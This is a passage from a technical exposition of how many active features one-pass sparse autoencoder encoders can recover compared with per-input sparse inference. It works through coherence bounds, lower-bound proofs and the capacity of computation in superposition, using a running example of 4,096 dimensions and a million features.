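Recovering only the support, and ignoring the values, is also impossible if an active feature can have any positive strength. This task tolerates some interference, as long as active latents end up above a threshold and inactive ones below it. The threshold must be zero, because latent i has to be off when nothing is active and on when feature i is active alone at any strength. When feature j is active alone, latent i must be off, so Gᵢⱼ ≤ 0. When feature i is also active at a small strength s, latent i must be on, so sGᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ > 0. This must hold for every s > 0, so Gᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The interference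 is therefore zero again, and the rank argument applies as before.

Support recovery therefore requires a limit on how much weaker one active feature can be than another. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) has a sufficient condition for an encoder that uses the transposed dictionary and keeps the k largest values. It finds the right support if

kμ ≤ (smallest active strength)/(2 × largest active strength)

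where μ is the coherence of the dictionary. The argument is the one for the first step of orthogonal matching pursuit, except that here the weakest active feature, not just the strongest, must outrank every inactive one. For features that are either 0 or 1, the condition becomes μ ≤ 1/(2k), as *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) notes.

In the running example, the coherence can be no lower than 0.0156. At that value, the condition allows 32 active features of equal strength, but only 3 if the strongest is ten times as strong as the weakest. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this problem by subtracting the strong features before it looks for weak ones. A one-pass encoder has to detect the weak features while the strong ones still interfere.

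Even when an encoder finds the correct support, it still gets the values wrong. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) bounds this error for soft thresholding, which subtracts the threshold from every value that passes it, as a ReLU with a negative bias does. The bound is a sum of terms for the noise, the interference from the other active features and the threshold. A JumpReLU does not subtract the threshold, but its values still include the interference.

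### Three directions in a plane

O'Neill and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three features in two dimensions. If the features are again the three unit vectors at 120 degrees, and each latent's encoder direction is its feature's own direction, so that E = Aᵀ, then every active feature lowers the other two latents by half its strength.

| True code x | Values before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Right support? |
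|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0.6, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, −0.8) | (0.7, 0.1, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.9, −0.3, −0.6) | (0.9, 0, 0) | No |

For x = (1, 1, 0), the encoder recovers the correct support but outputs 0.5 for each active value. Doubling the encoder weights would correct this code, but (1, 0, 0) would then be encoded as (2, 0, 0). For x = (1, 0.2, 0), the second latent stays off. In general, the weaker of two active features turns on its latent only if it is more than half as strong as the other.

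Per-input inference gets all four codes right. Any other non-negative code for the same activation adds an equal positive amount to all three strengths, so the true code has the smallest sum, and basis pursuit finds it. When the encoder already has the right support, a least-squares fit of y to the two chosen columns gives the exact strengths with less computation, though it is still a separate calculation for each input. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured a gap and attributes it to the absence of this least-squares step.

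Better encoder weights can't solve the problem. Feature 1 is active whenever y lies in the 240-degree wedge that runs from the direction of a₂ through a₁ to the direction of a₃. A latent with a linear map, a bias and a threshold is on in a half-plane, which can't match that wedge. For example, feature 1 is active in both of the codes (0.2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0, 1). The midpoint of their activations is 0.2a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₃, which equals 0.3a₂ + 0.3a₃ because the three vectors add up to zero. A latent that is on for both activations must also be on for the midpoint, where feature 1 is inactive.

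TopK does better in this example if it keeps two latents. For (1, 0.2, 0), the two largest latents are 0.9 and −0.3, which belong to the two active features, although the second value should be 0.2. The latents are always in the same order as the strengths because each latent equals 1.5 times its own feature's strength minus half the total strength.

This success depends on having only one more feature than there are dimensions. Suppose TopK must find every support of size k, for some k ≥ 2, whatever the feature strengths. A very weak active feature must outrank every inactive one, even when a strong feature j is also active. As the weak feature's strength approaches zero, this is possible only if feature j interferes equally with all the other latents. G is then the sum of a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries and a matrix whose rows are all identical, and such a sum has rank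 at least m − 1. TopK therefore needs at least m − 1 dimensions, which rules out substantial superposition.

### Approximate reading with k² log m dimensions

The impossibility results depend on demanding exact values or allowing arbitrarily faint features. Garg and colleagues relax both demands. They require every feature to be read to within an error ε, so that

|⟨bᵢ, y⟩ − xᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every k-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1. They may choose both the representation vectors aᵢ and the probe vectors bᵢ, which makes the task easier than reading a dictionary that training has already fixed. For a fixed ε, they prove that a number of dimensions of order k² log m is enough.

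Their construction uses the same unit vectors for representation and reading, and gives them low coherence. If μ is the coherence, each active feature disturbs any other reading by at most μ, so the total error is below ε when μ is below ε/k. To find such vectors, they fill the matrix with random entries of ±1/√d. The probability that two given columns have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every pair below μ as soon as

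d > 4 ln(m)/μ² = 4k² ln(m)/ε²

This formula has an explicit constant, so we can evaluate it for the running example. With d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000 and an error of 0.5, it gives a limit of k = 4.3, so it covers at most 4 active features. An error of 0.5 is lenient, just small enough to tell a feature at strength 1 from one at 0. With an error of 0.1, the formula doesn't cover even one active feature. The largest overlap in a random dictionary of this size is about 0.11, so one active feature can change another feature's reading by more than 0.1.

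The number of features that the construction can hold falls steeply as k increases. At an error of 0.5 and d = 4,096, it is about 6 × 10²⁷ if only 2 features are active at once, 8.9 million if 4 are active and 28,000 if 5 are active. For a fixed k, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions, which is the favourable result that Garg and colleagues emphasise. But to guarantee 250 active features among a million, the formula requires about 14 million dimensions, enough to give every feature its own.

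### Encoder directions that differ from decoder directions

Shi and colleagues note that, by the Welch bound, keeping kμ below ε takes at least on the order of k²/ε² dimensions when m is at least 2d. This doesn't establish a matching lower bound, because it doesn't rule out a better encoder with different probe vectors.

Such encoders exist even for dictionaries with very high coherence. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ and add a shared vector to each set:

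aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\*

bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*

Here a\* and b\* are unit vectors that are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ. When probe i reads feature j, the shared parts add almost nothing to the inner product, so it is roughly ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩. The features are therefore as readable as before, apart from a constant factor in the number of dimensions. With λ = 3, however, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while a feature's own probe and representation vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

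High coherence between decoder columns therefore does not prove that a one-pass encoder will fail. Researchers in signal processing have already studied choosing the probe vectors separately from the dictionary. Schnass and Vandergheynst's *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding* characterises the "sensing dictionaries" that give thresholding the best average performance.

The construction requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, the cosine similarity between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector is at least (1 − ε)/γ², where ε is the error. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the similarity is at least 0.9. This bound rarely constrains an SAE, because researchers usually fix the length of the decoder columns but not that of the encoder rows.

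Shi and colleagues compare the average error of reading features with and without separate probe vectors. They assume that the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, that there is no non-linearity, and that the unit-length feature directions are spread evenly, so that AAᵀ = (m/d)I. Under these assumptions, reading each feature with its own direction produces m/d times the squared error of the best linear reading, or 244 times in the running example.

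However, we can learn little from this ratio about the benefit of changing the probes' directions. For an evenly spread dictionary, the best probe vectors point in the same directions as the features but are shorter by a factor of d/m. The improvement comes from shrinking every estimate almost to zero, which still leaves 99.6% of the variance unexplained. In a dictionary with uneven overlaps, changing the directions can also help.

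### Why almost k² dimensions are necessary

Since coherence can't settle the matter, Garg and colleagues work directly with the matrix G = BᵀA, where the columns of B are the probe vectors. They prove that for a fixed error, d must be at least of order

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

whatever the representation and probe vectors are. This nearly matches the k² log m of their construction. The proof finds one probe and k features that all push its reading in the same direction.

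The argument first uses a theorem by Noga Alon on matrices close to the identity. If an r × r matrix has ones on its diagonal, all its other entries are smaller than η in absolute value, and η is between 1/√r and 1/2, then its rank is at least of order log r/(η² log(1/η)). The diagonal entries of G are within ε of 1, and rescaling the rows makes them exactly 1 without changing the rank. Taking η to be about ε/k gives a lower bound on the rank of order (k²/log k) log r. If d is smaller than this, every set of r features contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k.

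With only one such pair, the total error can still be below ε, so the proof needs many features that interfere with the same probe. Turán's theorem from graph theory guarantees that they exist. Consider a graph with a point for each feature, where two points are connected if either feature interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k. Every set of r points contains a connected pair, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least about m²/(2r) connections.

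With r = m/(4k + 1), this is enough for some probe to have 2k features that each disturb it by more than ε/k. At least k of these disturbances have the same sign. If k features whose disturbances share a sign are active at strength 1 and all others are inactive, the probe's reading moves by more than ε even though its own feature is absent, so the encoder fails.

The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. In the running example with an error of 0.5, the theorem applies for k up to 36. But the bound has an unspecified constant, so it doesn't show how far above 4 the true limit is.

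A cruder argument does give a number, but it loses the logarithms. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and latent i must be above its threshold exactly when feature i is active. We can rescale each row of G so that its diagonal entry is 1. By the same reasoning as in the Welch bound, the squared entries of a rank-d matrix with this diagonal sum to at least m²/d, so the squared entries in some row sum to at least m/d, which is 244 here.

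The thresholds limit the other entries in that row. The positive entries for any k features must add up to less than 1, or those features could turn on the latent by themselves. The negative entries for any k − 1 features must add up to more than −1, or they could turn off the latent when its own feature is active. So the largest k positive entries and the largest k − 1 negative ones contribute less than 2 to the sum of squares, and every remaining entry is smaller than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value. Together with the diagonal entry, this gives

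m/d < 3 + m/(k − 1)²

For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, k can be at most 65. This limit holds for every dictionary and every choice of encoder weights and thresholds, even when the encoder only has to find the support of a binary code. Basis pursuit with a Gaussian dictionary recovers exact values for every support up to a k of about 150.

### Activation functions and the case of TopK

Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to binary features and thresholds, with the same order of growth. The extension also covers encoders with a bias and an activation function, as long as the function is increasing and acts on each latent separately. A bias only moves the threshold, and an increasing function keeps the readings in the same order. If ReLU(⟨bᵢ, y⟩ + cᵢ) is positive exactly when feature i is active, then a threshold on ⟨bᵢ, y⟩ separates the same inputs. The same argument works for JumpReLU.

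TopK doesn't fit this description because whether it keeps a latent depends on the values of all the others, so its threshold changes from input to input. Interference that raises every latent by the same amount could push inactive latents over a fixed threshold, but it wouldn't change which latents TopK keeps. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) groups ReLU and TopK encoders in the "linear decoding regime" and cites Garg and colleagues for the claim that increasing activation functions add no capacity. Garg and colleagues' corollary doesn't establish this for TopK.

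The conclusion is nevertheless right for encoders that must handle every code, and comparing latents in pairs shows why. Suppose TopK finds the support of every binary code with exactly k active features. Then latent i must be larger than latent l whenever feature i is active and feature l is not, and smaller in the opposite case, regardless of which other k − 1 features are active. These comparisons do not depend on the changing threshold.

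Now group the features into m/2 pairs. For a pair (i, l) and a pair (p, q), calculate

Gᵢₚ − Gᵢ_q − Gₗₚ + Gₗ_q

These numbers form a new matrix with m/2 rows and rank still at most d. Adding the two inequalities for latents i and l, with suitable choices of the other active features, shows that the absolute values of any k − 1 off-diagonal entries in a row add up to less than the diagonal entry. This is the same kind of restriction as before, so the same counting applies and again gives a limit of 65 active features in the running example. The proof with Alon's and Turán's theorems also works for this matrix, so TopK too needs almost k² dimensions, though the constant may differ.

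These limits all apply to the worst-case code. The proofs work by choosing one latent and activating the features that interfere with it most. A million features can form about 8 × 10²⁷ sets of five, and a guarantee for k = 5 breaks if the encoder fails on any one of them. Vompa shows that on the order of k log m dimensions are enough if the encoder only has to succeed with high probability on a support chosen independently of a random dictionary.

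## Theorems on one-pass encoders for typical inputs

The worst-case inputs that produce the quadratic limit almost never occur when the choice of active features does not depend on the dictionary. Interference then grows like the square root of k. In the running example (d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000), the number of active features covered by the guarantee rises from 4 to 26.

### Why interference mostly cancels

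Suppose the encoder reads each feature with that feature's own unit-length direction. The error in reading feature i is then the interference

⟨aᵢ, y⟩ − xᵢ = the sum over the other active features j of xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

If the directions are independent and uniformly distributed over the unit sphere, the inner product of any two is as likely to be positive as negative. Its square is 1/d on average, because the squared inner products of aⱼ with d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average. The inner product of two directions therefore typically has magnitude about 1/√d, or 0.0156 in the example.

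Since the overlaps are independent, their variances add. With k features active at strength 1, the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d), which is 0.08 for k = 26. The worst-case bound is k times the largest overlap in the dictionary (about 0.11 for random directions), or 2.9. The cancellation comes from the signs of the inner products, not the signs of the features, so it also occurs with the non-negative codes of an SAE.

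### The high-probability bound

The encoder reads a million features, and a few of those readings will be much further off than one standard deviation. Vompa therefore bounds the chance of a large error. The even moments of an inner product U = ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ are never larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d, which implies that the average of exp(λU) is at most exp(λ²/(2d)) for every λ. For a fixed aᵢ, the overlaps with different active features are independent, so these averages multiply. If no feature is stronger than 1, Markov's inequality then gives

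P(|error on feature i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−λε + λ²k/(2d))

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = dε/k, where it equals 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). The chance that any of the m readings is off by ε or more is at most m times this. To keep it below a chosen failure probability q, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/q)

All the constants are explicit. With an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula allows 26 active features in the example. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million only lowers this to 18, because q is inside the logarithm. Reducing the error has a much larger effect, with only one active feature allowed at an error of 0.1.

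The proof's bound is fairly tight. Vompa compared a normal approximation of the failure rate with 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of k (2 to 24), m (512 to 4,096) and d (64 to 512), and found that the approximation and the simulations converge as failures become rare. For the running example, the approximation raises the limit from 26 to about 31.

### False detections and the separating threshold

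Vompa's bound on the failure probability is the sum of two terms:

- for inactive features, 2(m − k) exp(−dε²/(2k))
- for active features, 2k exp(−dε²/(2(k − 1)))

An inactive feature receives interference from all k active features, while an active feature receives it only from the other k − 1. This makes little difference to the exponents, but there are far more inactive features. With 26 active features in the example, the inactive term is 0.0056 and the active term is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so nearly all the risk is that one of the 999,974 inactive features gets a large reading by chance.

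To find the support, the encoder needs a threshold that lies above every inactive reading and below every active one. Suppose all inactive readings are below e₀, all active readings are off by less than e₁, and the weakest active feature has strength s. A separating threshold exists if

e₀ < s − e₁

and any value between the two sides will do. If every active feature has strength 1 and both errors are limited to 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. But false detections are the greater danger, so a higher threshold is better. At 0.6, counting only errors in the harmful direction, the same kind of calculation guarantees the right support for up to 38 active features with a failure probability below 1%.

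If TopK keeps exactly k latents, it finds the support whenever the smallest active reading is larger than the largest inactive one.

Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it. Vompa points out that this multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so it doesn't change which features are separable. But rescaling can make a fixed threshold more practical. When activations have length √d, the interference has a standard deviation of about 1 for any k, while a feature at strength 1 gives a reading of about √(d/k), or 12.6 for k = 26. The same threshold therefore excludes inactive features for both simple and complicated inputs.

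### How quickly the encoder fails beyond the limit

The theorem requires all million readings to be right at once. An SAE could be useful with a few mistakes per input, and the normal approximation roughly predicts how many there will be. For random directions and equal strengths, TopK finds exactly the right support on about half of inputs when k is just under 80. At k = 100 it rarely finds the exact support, but on average about 97 of the 100 latents it keeps are correct.

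At k = 250, the working figure for per-input inference, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would let through about 21,000 inactive features on every input. TopK would keep only 250 latents, about 155 of them correct. As k grows, a one-pass encoder therefore gets worse gradually, whereas basis pursuit goes from success to failure over a narrow range.

### Noise and faint features

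Suppose the activation also contains noise, so that y = Ax + z, where the entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The noise in the output of a unit-length probe also has variance σ², whatever the dimension. Vompa divides the allowed error between noise and interference. If the allowed error is 0.5 and is split equally, the number of active features in the example falls from 26 to 6.

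Splitting the error this way simplifies the proof but overstates the effect of noise, because noise and interference are unlikely to reach their bounds together. As Vompa notes, they are independent, so their variances add. For Gaussian noise the total variance is k/d + σ², so the noise adds as much variance as dσ² more active features. The average squared length of the noise is also dσ², and that of Ax is about k, so noise as strong as the signal halves the limit on active features, to 13.

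Faint features can be treated in the same way. The interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, and k appears in the bound only because that sum is at most k. The 999,800 features with a strength of 0.001 each made the stability guarantee for basis pursuit useless, but their squared strengths add up to only about 1. Here, together they add only about as much interference as one more feature at full strength.

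### Features of unequal strength

The classical analysis of how strong features drown out weak ones is by Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*. They compared three ways of finding the support from noisy activations when the dictionary is a random Gaussian matrix:

- Thresholding keeps the k features with the largest absolute inner products with y, much as TopK does. Their conference paper, *Resolution Limits of Sparse Coding in High Dimensions*, proves essentially the same condition for a fixed threshold.
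- The lasso is the per-input optimisation with a squared error and an L1 penalty.
- Maximum likelihood tries every set of k columns and chooses the one that fits y best. It is infeasible at scale, but no other method can do better if all it knows about x is that k entries are non-zero.

The results depend on two ratios. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared length of Ax divided by that of the noise. MAR, the minimum-to-average ratio, is the squared strength of the weakest active feature divided by the average squared strength of the active features. It equals 1 when all active features are equally strong.

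| Method | Condition on d | Largest k, negligible noise | Largest k, noise as strong as signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | 8(1 + SNR)/(MAR · SNR) · k ln(m − k) is enough | 37 | 18 |
| Lasso | 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1, for high SNR | 143 | Not known to Fletcher and colleagues |
| Maximum likelihood | at least 2/(MAR · SNR) · k ln(m − k) + k − 1 | no useful limit | at most 143 |

The values of k are for the running example with equal strengths. All the conditions hold in the limit of large problems, so they don't include a failure probability. Fletcher and colleagues tested the thresholding condition on dictionaries of 100 columns, with 1,000 trials per setting, and found that it closely matched the point where the success rate fell below about 99.5%.

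When noise is negligible and strengths are equal, the thresholding condition becomes d > 8k ln(m − k). Vompa's bound has the same factor of 8 at an error of 0.5, because in both cases the allowed error is half the strength of an active feature.

The lasso condition comes from *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, in which Wainwright proved that the lasso almost always succeeds above the threshold and almost always fails below it. The resulting 143 is lower than the 227 for basis pursuit because the lasso must recover the exact support from a noisy activation, which changes the logarithm from ln(m/k) to ln(m − k). Fletcher and Rangan later showed in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit from Noisy Measurements* that 2k ln(m − k) dimensions are also enough for orthogonal matching pursuit, which gives 148.

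When the features are equally strong and there is little noise, thresholding therefore needs at most about four times as many dimensions as the lasso. In general the factor is up to 4/MAR, because the number of dimensions the lasso needs doesn't depend on MAR as long as the noise is small compared with the weakest feature. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the lasso's main advantage is detecting weak features, since both methods need d to grow like k log m.

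In the example, the thresholding condition implies that, with negligible noise, one pass reliably detects a feature if its squared strength is at least 2.7% of the sum of all the squared strengths. At most 37 features can meet this requirement at once, and only if they are almost equally strong. A feature at half strength meets it alongside nine features at full strength but not alongside ten, and a feature at a tenth of full strength doesn't meet it alongside even one.

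Thresholding treats the other active features as noise, so removing the actual noise helps only up to a point. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this limit by subtracting the strong features first. Vompa's IHT-SAE makes a similar correction in a sparse autoencoder by refining the one-pass estimate over several rounds.

### What is random in these theorems

Vompa's theorem holds for any fixed support, no matter how its features are related. The probability is over the draw of the dictionary, the feature strengths and the noise, and the strengths and noise must be independent of the dictionary. The supports can therefore come from any distribution, even one where some features nearly always occur together, as long as the directions were drawn independently of the supports.

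A trained network has one dictionary, so we need to convert a probability over dictionaries into a statement about most of them. If the failure probability averaged over dictionaries and inputs is 1%, then at most 10% of dictionaries fail on more than 10% of inputs. A random dictionary is therefore likely to work on most inputs, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular dictionary will.

The more serious difficulty is that training fits the directions to the data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. This makes both easier to detect in a sentence about Christmas in December, but could cause a false detection of "December" in one about Christmas in July. Even a small systematic overlap can cause errors, because overlaps of the same sign add up in proportion to k instead of √k. If 26 active features each overlap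 with an inactive feature's direction by 0.02, they raise its reading by 0.52, which is above a threshold of 0.5. An overlap of 0.02 is only slightly larger than the typical 0.0156 between random directions.

Training could also do better than chance by giving nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. The figure of 26 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a trained network. Vompa calls the link between the theory and language models speculative and acknowledges that real feature directions may not be uniformly distributed.

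Other theorems keep the dictionary fixed and make something else random. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, prove that thresholding succeeds on most supports if the dictionary has low coherence μ and also low *average coherence*

ν = the largest value, over all features i, of |the sum over j ≠ i of ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| / (m − 1)

Average coherence matters for non-negative codes. If k features are active at strength 1 and the support is random, the interference on any reading averages at most about kν and varies around that average by at most on the order of √k · μ. A low ν means positive and negative overlaps balance for every feature, so the strengths don't need random signs. Bajwa and colleagues point out that the lasso guarantees available at the time for general fixed dictionaries needed random signs to handle more than about √d active features.

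Both coherences are easy to compute for an SAE decoder. If μ is close to 1/√d and ν is at most of order 1/d, the theorem covers most supports of up to order d/log d features of similar strength. However, the limit on k is of order 1/(μ² log d), and μ is the worst overlap in the whole dictionary. A single pair of related features with an inner product of 0.5 reduces 1/μ² to 4, and dividing by log d then brings the limit below one active feature. The theorem also assumes that every support of a given size is equally likely, which is unrealistic for language.

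*Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) allows any support and any fixed dictionary, and makes only the strengths random. It studies several activations that share a support. Its condition for thresholding is that √k · μ is small compared with the ratio of the weakest feature's strength to the strongest's, so a tenfold spread in strengths raises the sufficient number of dimensions about a hundredfold. In simulations with 841 directions in 29 dimensions, thresholding did so badly that the paper omits it from the plots, while the two more elaborate methods worked. The theorem assumes random signs, so it doesn't cover the non-negative codes of an SAE.

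### Three regimes compared

The survey by Shi and colleagues compares types of decoder but gives no general formula for a linear map followed by a non-linearity, because the result depends on the distribution of inputs. Vompa's bound gives a formula for the case where the directions are random and the supports are chosen independently of them.

| | Per-input inference | One pass, typical inputs | One pass, all inputs |
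|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for d | 2k ln(m/k) | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/q) | 4k² ln(m)/ε² |
| Dictionary | Random Gaussian | Random, independent of the support | Chosen for low coherence |
| What it gives | Exact strengths, no noise | All readings within ε, with probability 1 − q | All readings within ε, always |
| Example, ε = 0.5 and q = 1% | about 250 active features | 26 | 4 |
| Dimensions for k = 250 | about 4,100 | about 38,000 | about 14 million |

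The limit of 4 is for the construction of Garg and colleagues, and no one-pass encoder can exceed 65.

For a fixed error and failure probability, the first two formulas both grow roughly like k log m, but in the example they differ by a factor of nine. A factor of four comes from the constants, which are 2 for per-input inference and 2/ε² = 8 for one pass at an error of 0.5. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from the logarithms, which are ln(m/k) = 8.3 for per-input inference at k = 250 and ln(2m/q) = 19.1 for one pass.

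The constant also depends on how accurate the readings have to be. At an error of 0.1 it is 200, and 250 active features would need about 956,000 dimensions. That is almost as many dimensions as features, so there is hardly any superposition left, even though the rate is still k log m.

Some of the ninefold difference comes from comparing different types of guarantee. The formula for per-input inference gives roughly the point where basis pursuit stops working, while the one-pass formula gives a sufficient condition with a 1% failure rate. The comparison by Fletcher and colleagues is fairer because all the methods have the same task. In that comparison, the factor is about four when strengths are equal and much larger when they are unequal.

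## Theorems on what the network itself can read and compute

The theorems so far concern an outside observer who decodes an activation. The network also has to use its features, and each of its layers starts with a linear map, as an SAE encoder does. If training keeps only features that the next layer can use, a one-pass encoder may be able to find them all. The number of active features might then stay well below the roughly 250 that per-input inference allows in the running example (d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000).

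### The case for loosely packed features

A neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of function of y as an SAE latent, so interference that causes errors in one would cause errors in the other. If the network stored a feature so densely that only basis pursuit could recover it, the next layer couldn't use that feature, and storing it that way would do little to reduce the training loss.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, require a linear reading of a feature to be within a small error ε of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent. The next layer needs this accuracy, not just a way to tell present from absent, so that it can combine two readings, for example to detect that both features are present (their AND). The quadratic limit of Garg and colleagues is based on essentially the same accuracy requirement.

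They also claim that without such a margin, there may be no layer that makes the AND of two features linearly separable, but their example doesn't show this. In the example, the activation is a point in a square, and each feature is present when its own coordinate is positive. Both are present exactly when the smaller coordinate is positive, and a layer of ReLUs can compute the smaller coordinate as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin does matter for accuracy. Without it, points on either side of the boundary can be almost identical, so no layer can turn the coordinates into readings close to 0 and 1.

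The argument for loose packing has gaps. A layer typically has only a few times d neurons, so it can't read a million features separately. It needs only the combinations it uses, and it can tolerate occasional errors. At k = 100 in the example, TopK with random directions gets about 97 of 100 latents right, so a network could benefit from packing its features more densely than the guarantee of 26 allows.

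### Reading combinations of features

Combining features in one step is harder than reading them. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs to report the AND of every pair of features, assuming a random Gaussian dictionary, a random support and features that are either 0 or 1. Each pair has its own output unit, which adds the readings of the two features. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both are active, 1 if only one is and 0 if neither is, so a natural threshold is 1.5.

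Most of the risk comes from pairs with one active feature, where interference of 0.5 causes a false detection. Measured in standard deviations of the interference, √(k/d), the largest error among the k active features is about √(2 ln k), and the largest among the inactive ones is about √(2 ln(m − k)). Some pair combines the two, so all outputs are correct with high probability if

d > 4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

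and almost never if d is clearly below this. In the example, the limit is 17 active features. Raising the threshold to about 1.6 increases it to 24. The corresponding limit for reading the features themselves, with a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, was 37. All three figures come from formulas for the limit of large sizes.

The layer in this theorem would need 5 × 10¹¹ output units, one for each pair. A real network has to share neurons among its computations and pass the results on in compressed form.

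### Sharing neurons among computations

Hänni and colleagues show how neurons can be shared by connecting each one to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron then fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features i and j, they average the neurons connected to both. If only one of the two is active, a few of these neurons still fire because their subsets contain another active feature, but averaging keeps the error small.

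If the inputs are in superposition and the number of active features is fixed, √m neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors can be very large. For inputs not in superposition, the bound is of order (log m)⁸, which Shi and colleagues calculate as about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

The errors would accumulate over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers, which take features encoded in superposition and return the same features with less interference. The network then needs a width of about m^(2/3) · k², again up to logarithmic factors, so a network of width d can handle about d^1.5/k³ features. If we ignore the logarithms, a width of 4,096 allows about 33,000 features when two are active at once. With four active, it allows only 4,096, which is one feature per dimension and therefore no superposition.

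In an appendix, they suggest that the number of features a network can store and compute with is probably near d², up to logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues point out that this estimate is not a theorem, and that the published argument for the d^1.5 construction is a proof sketch.

### Counting what the weights must specify

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a limit in the other direction. In its setup, a network must compute an ordered list of m′ outputs, each the AND of two inputs. The architecture is the same for every list, so only the parameters determine which list the network computes.

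Two different lists need different parameters, and B bits can take at most 2^B different values. There are m′! ways to order the outputs alone, so some lists require

B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂(m′/e)

This argument holds for any activation function and any wiring, even if the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit choose a large set of lists, any two of which give different answers on a sizeable fraction of inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. If a network errs on less than half that fraction, its outputs still identify the list it is computing, so the number of bits must again be of order m′ log m′.

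A network with a fixed number of d × d matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of d² bits, so it can compute at most on the order of d²/log d outputs. For a million outputs, the formula gives 18.5 million bits. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so slightly more than one bit per weight would satisfy the bound.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family. A single fixed task can need far fewer parameters. For example, the pairwise construction of Hänni and colleagues computes about m²/2 outputs, on the order of d⁴, with roughly √m neurons. This does not contradict the bound, because computing all pairs is only one task. Adler and Shavit's bound weakens to the order of m′ bits if the network may produce its outputs in any order and make some errors.

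They also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. In the simplest case, the network assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and routes both inputs to those neurons. A bias of −1 cancels the signal from one input alone, and further averaging and thresholding remove the remaining interference. The result is exact, so any number of these computations can follow one another. But the construction assumes at most two active inputs, and extending it to k active inputs adds a factor of k · 2ᵏ · log m, which exceeds a billion at k = 26.

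### Why storage is exponential and computation is not

An activation only has to encode which features are active on the current input. There are about (em/k)ᵏ possible supports, so this takes about k log₂(em/k) bits. This number grows with the logarithm of m, so m can be exponential in d when k is fixed.

The weights have to specify what happens to every feature, including the ones that are inactive on this input. The number of bits this takes grows slightly faster than the number of features, m. The construction of Garg and colleagues can store 6 × 10²⁷ features with two active at once. To rearrange those features in any chosen order, a network would need about 5 × 10²⁹ bits of parameters.

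Limiting m has little effect on k. If m were as large as d² (16.8 million), the working figure for per-input inference would fall from about 250 to 180 active features, and the one-pass guarantee for typical inputs would fall from 26 to 23. The computation bounds are therefore more relevant to the width of an SAE than to its L0.

### What the bounds imply for SAE width

| Result | Number of features | Example, d = 4,096 | Status |
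|---|---|---|---|
| Storage with two active features | Exponential in d | 6 × 10²⁷ | Proved |
| Deep network with correction layers | About d^1.5/k³ | 33,000 for k = 2, logarithms ignored | Proof sketch |
| Informal estimate for usable features | About d² | 17 million, logarithms ignored | Not proved |
| Upper limit from counting parameters | Order of d²/log d | 0.9 million per d × d matrix at 1 bit per weight, 12 million at 16 bits | Proved for families of tasks |

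If a network only stored features, its dimension would put no practical ceiling on the width of an SAE. The d^1.5 construction gives a lower bound on the number of usable features, so it doesn't set a ceiling either. Hänni and colleagues recommend making the width grow as d², and note that early SAEs were narrower. In the example, an SAE with d² latents would have about 137 billion encoder and decoder weights, roughly 20 times the 6.7 billion parameters of the LLaMA model it would be used to analyse.

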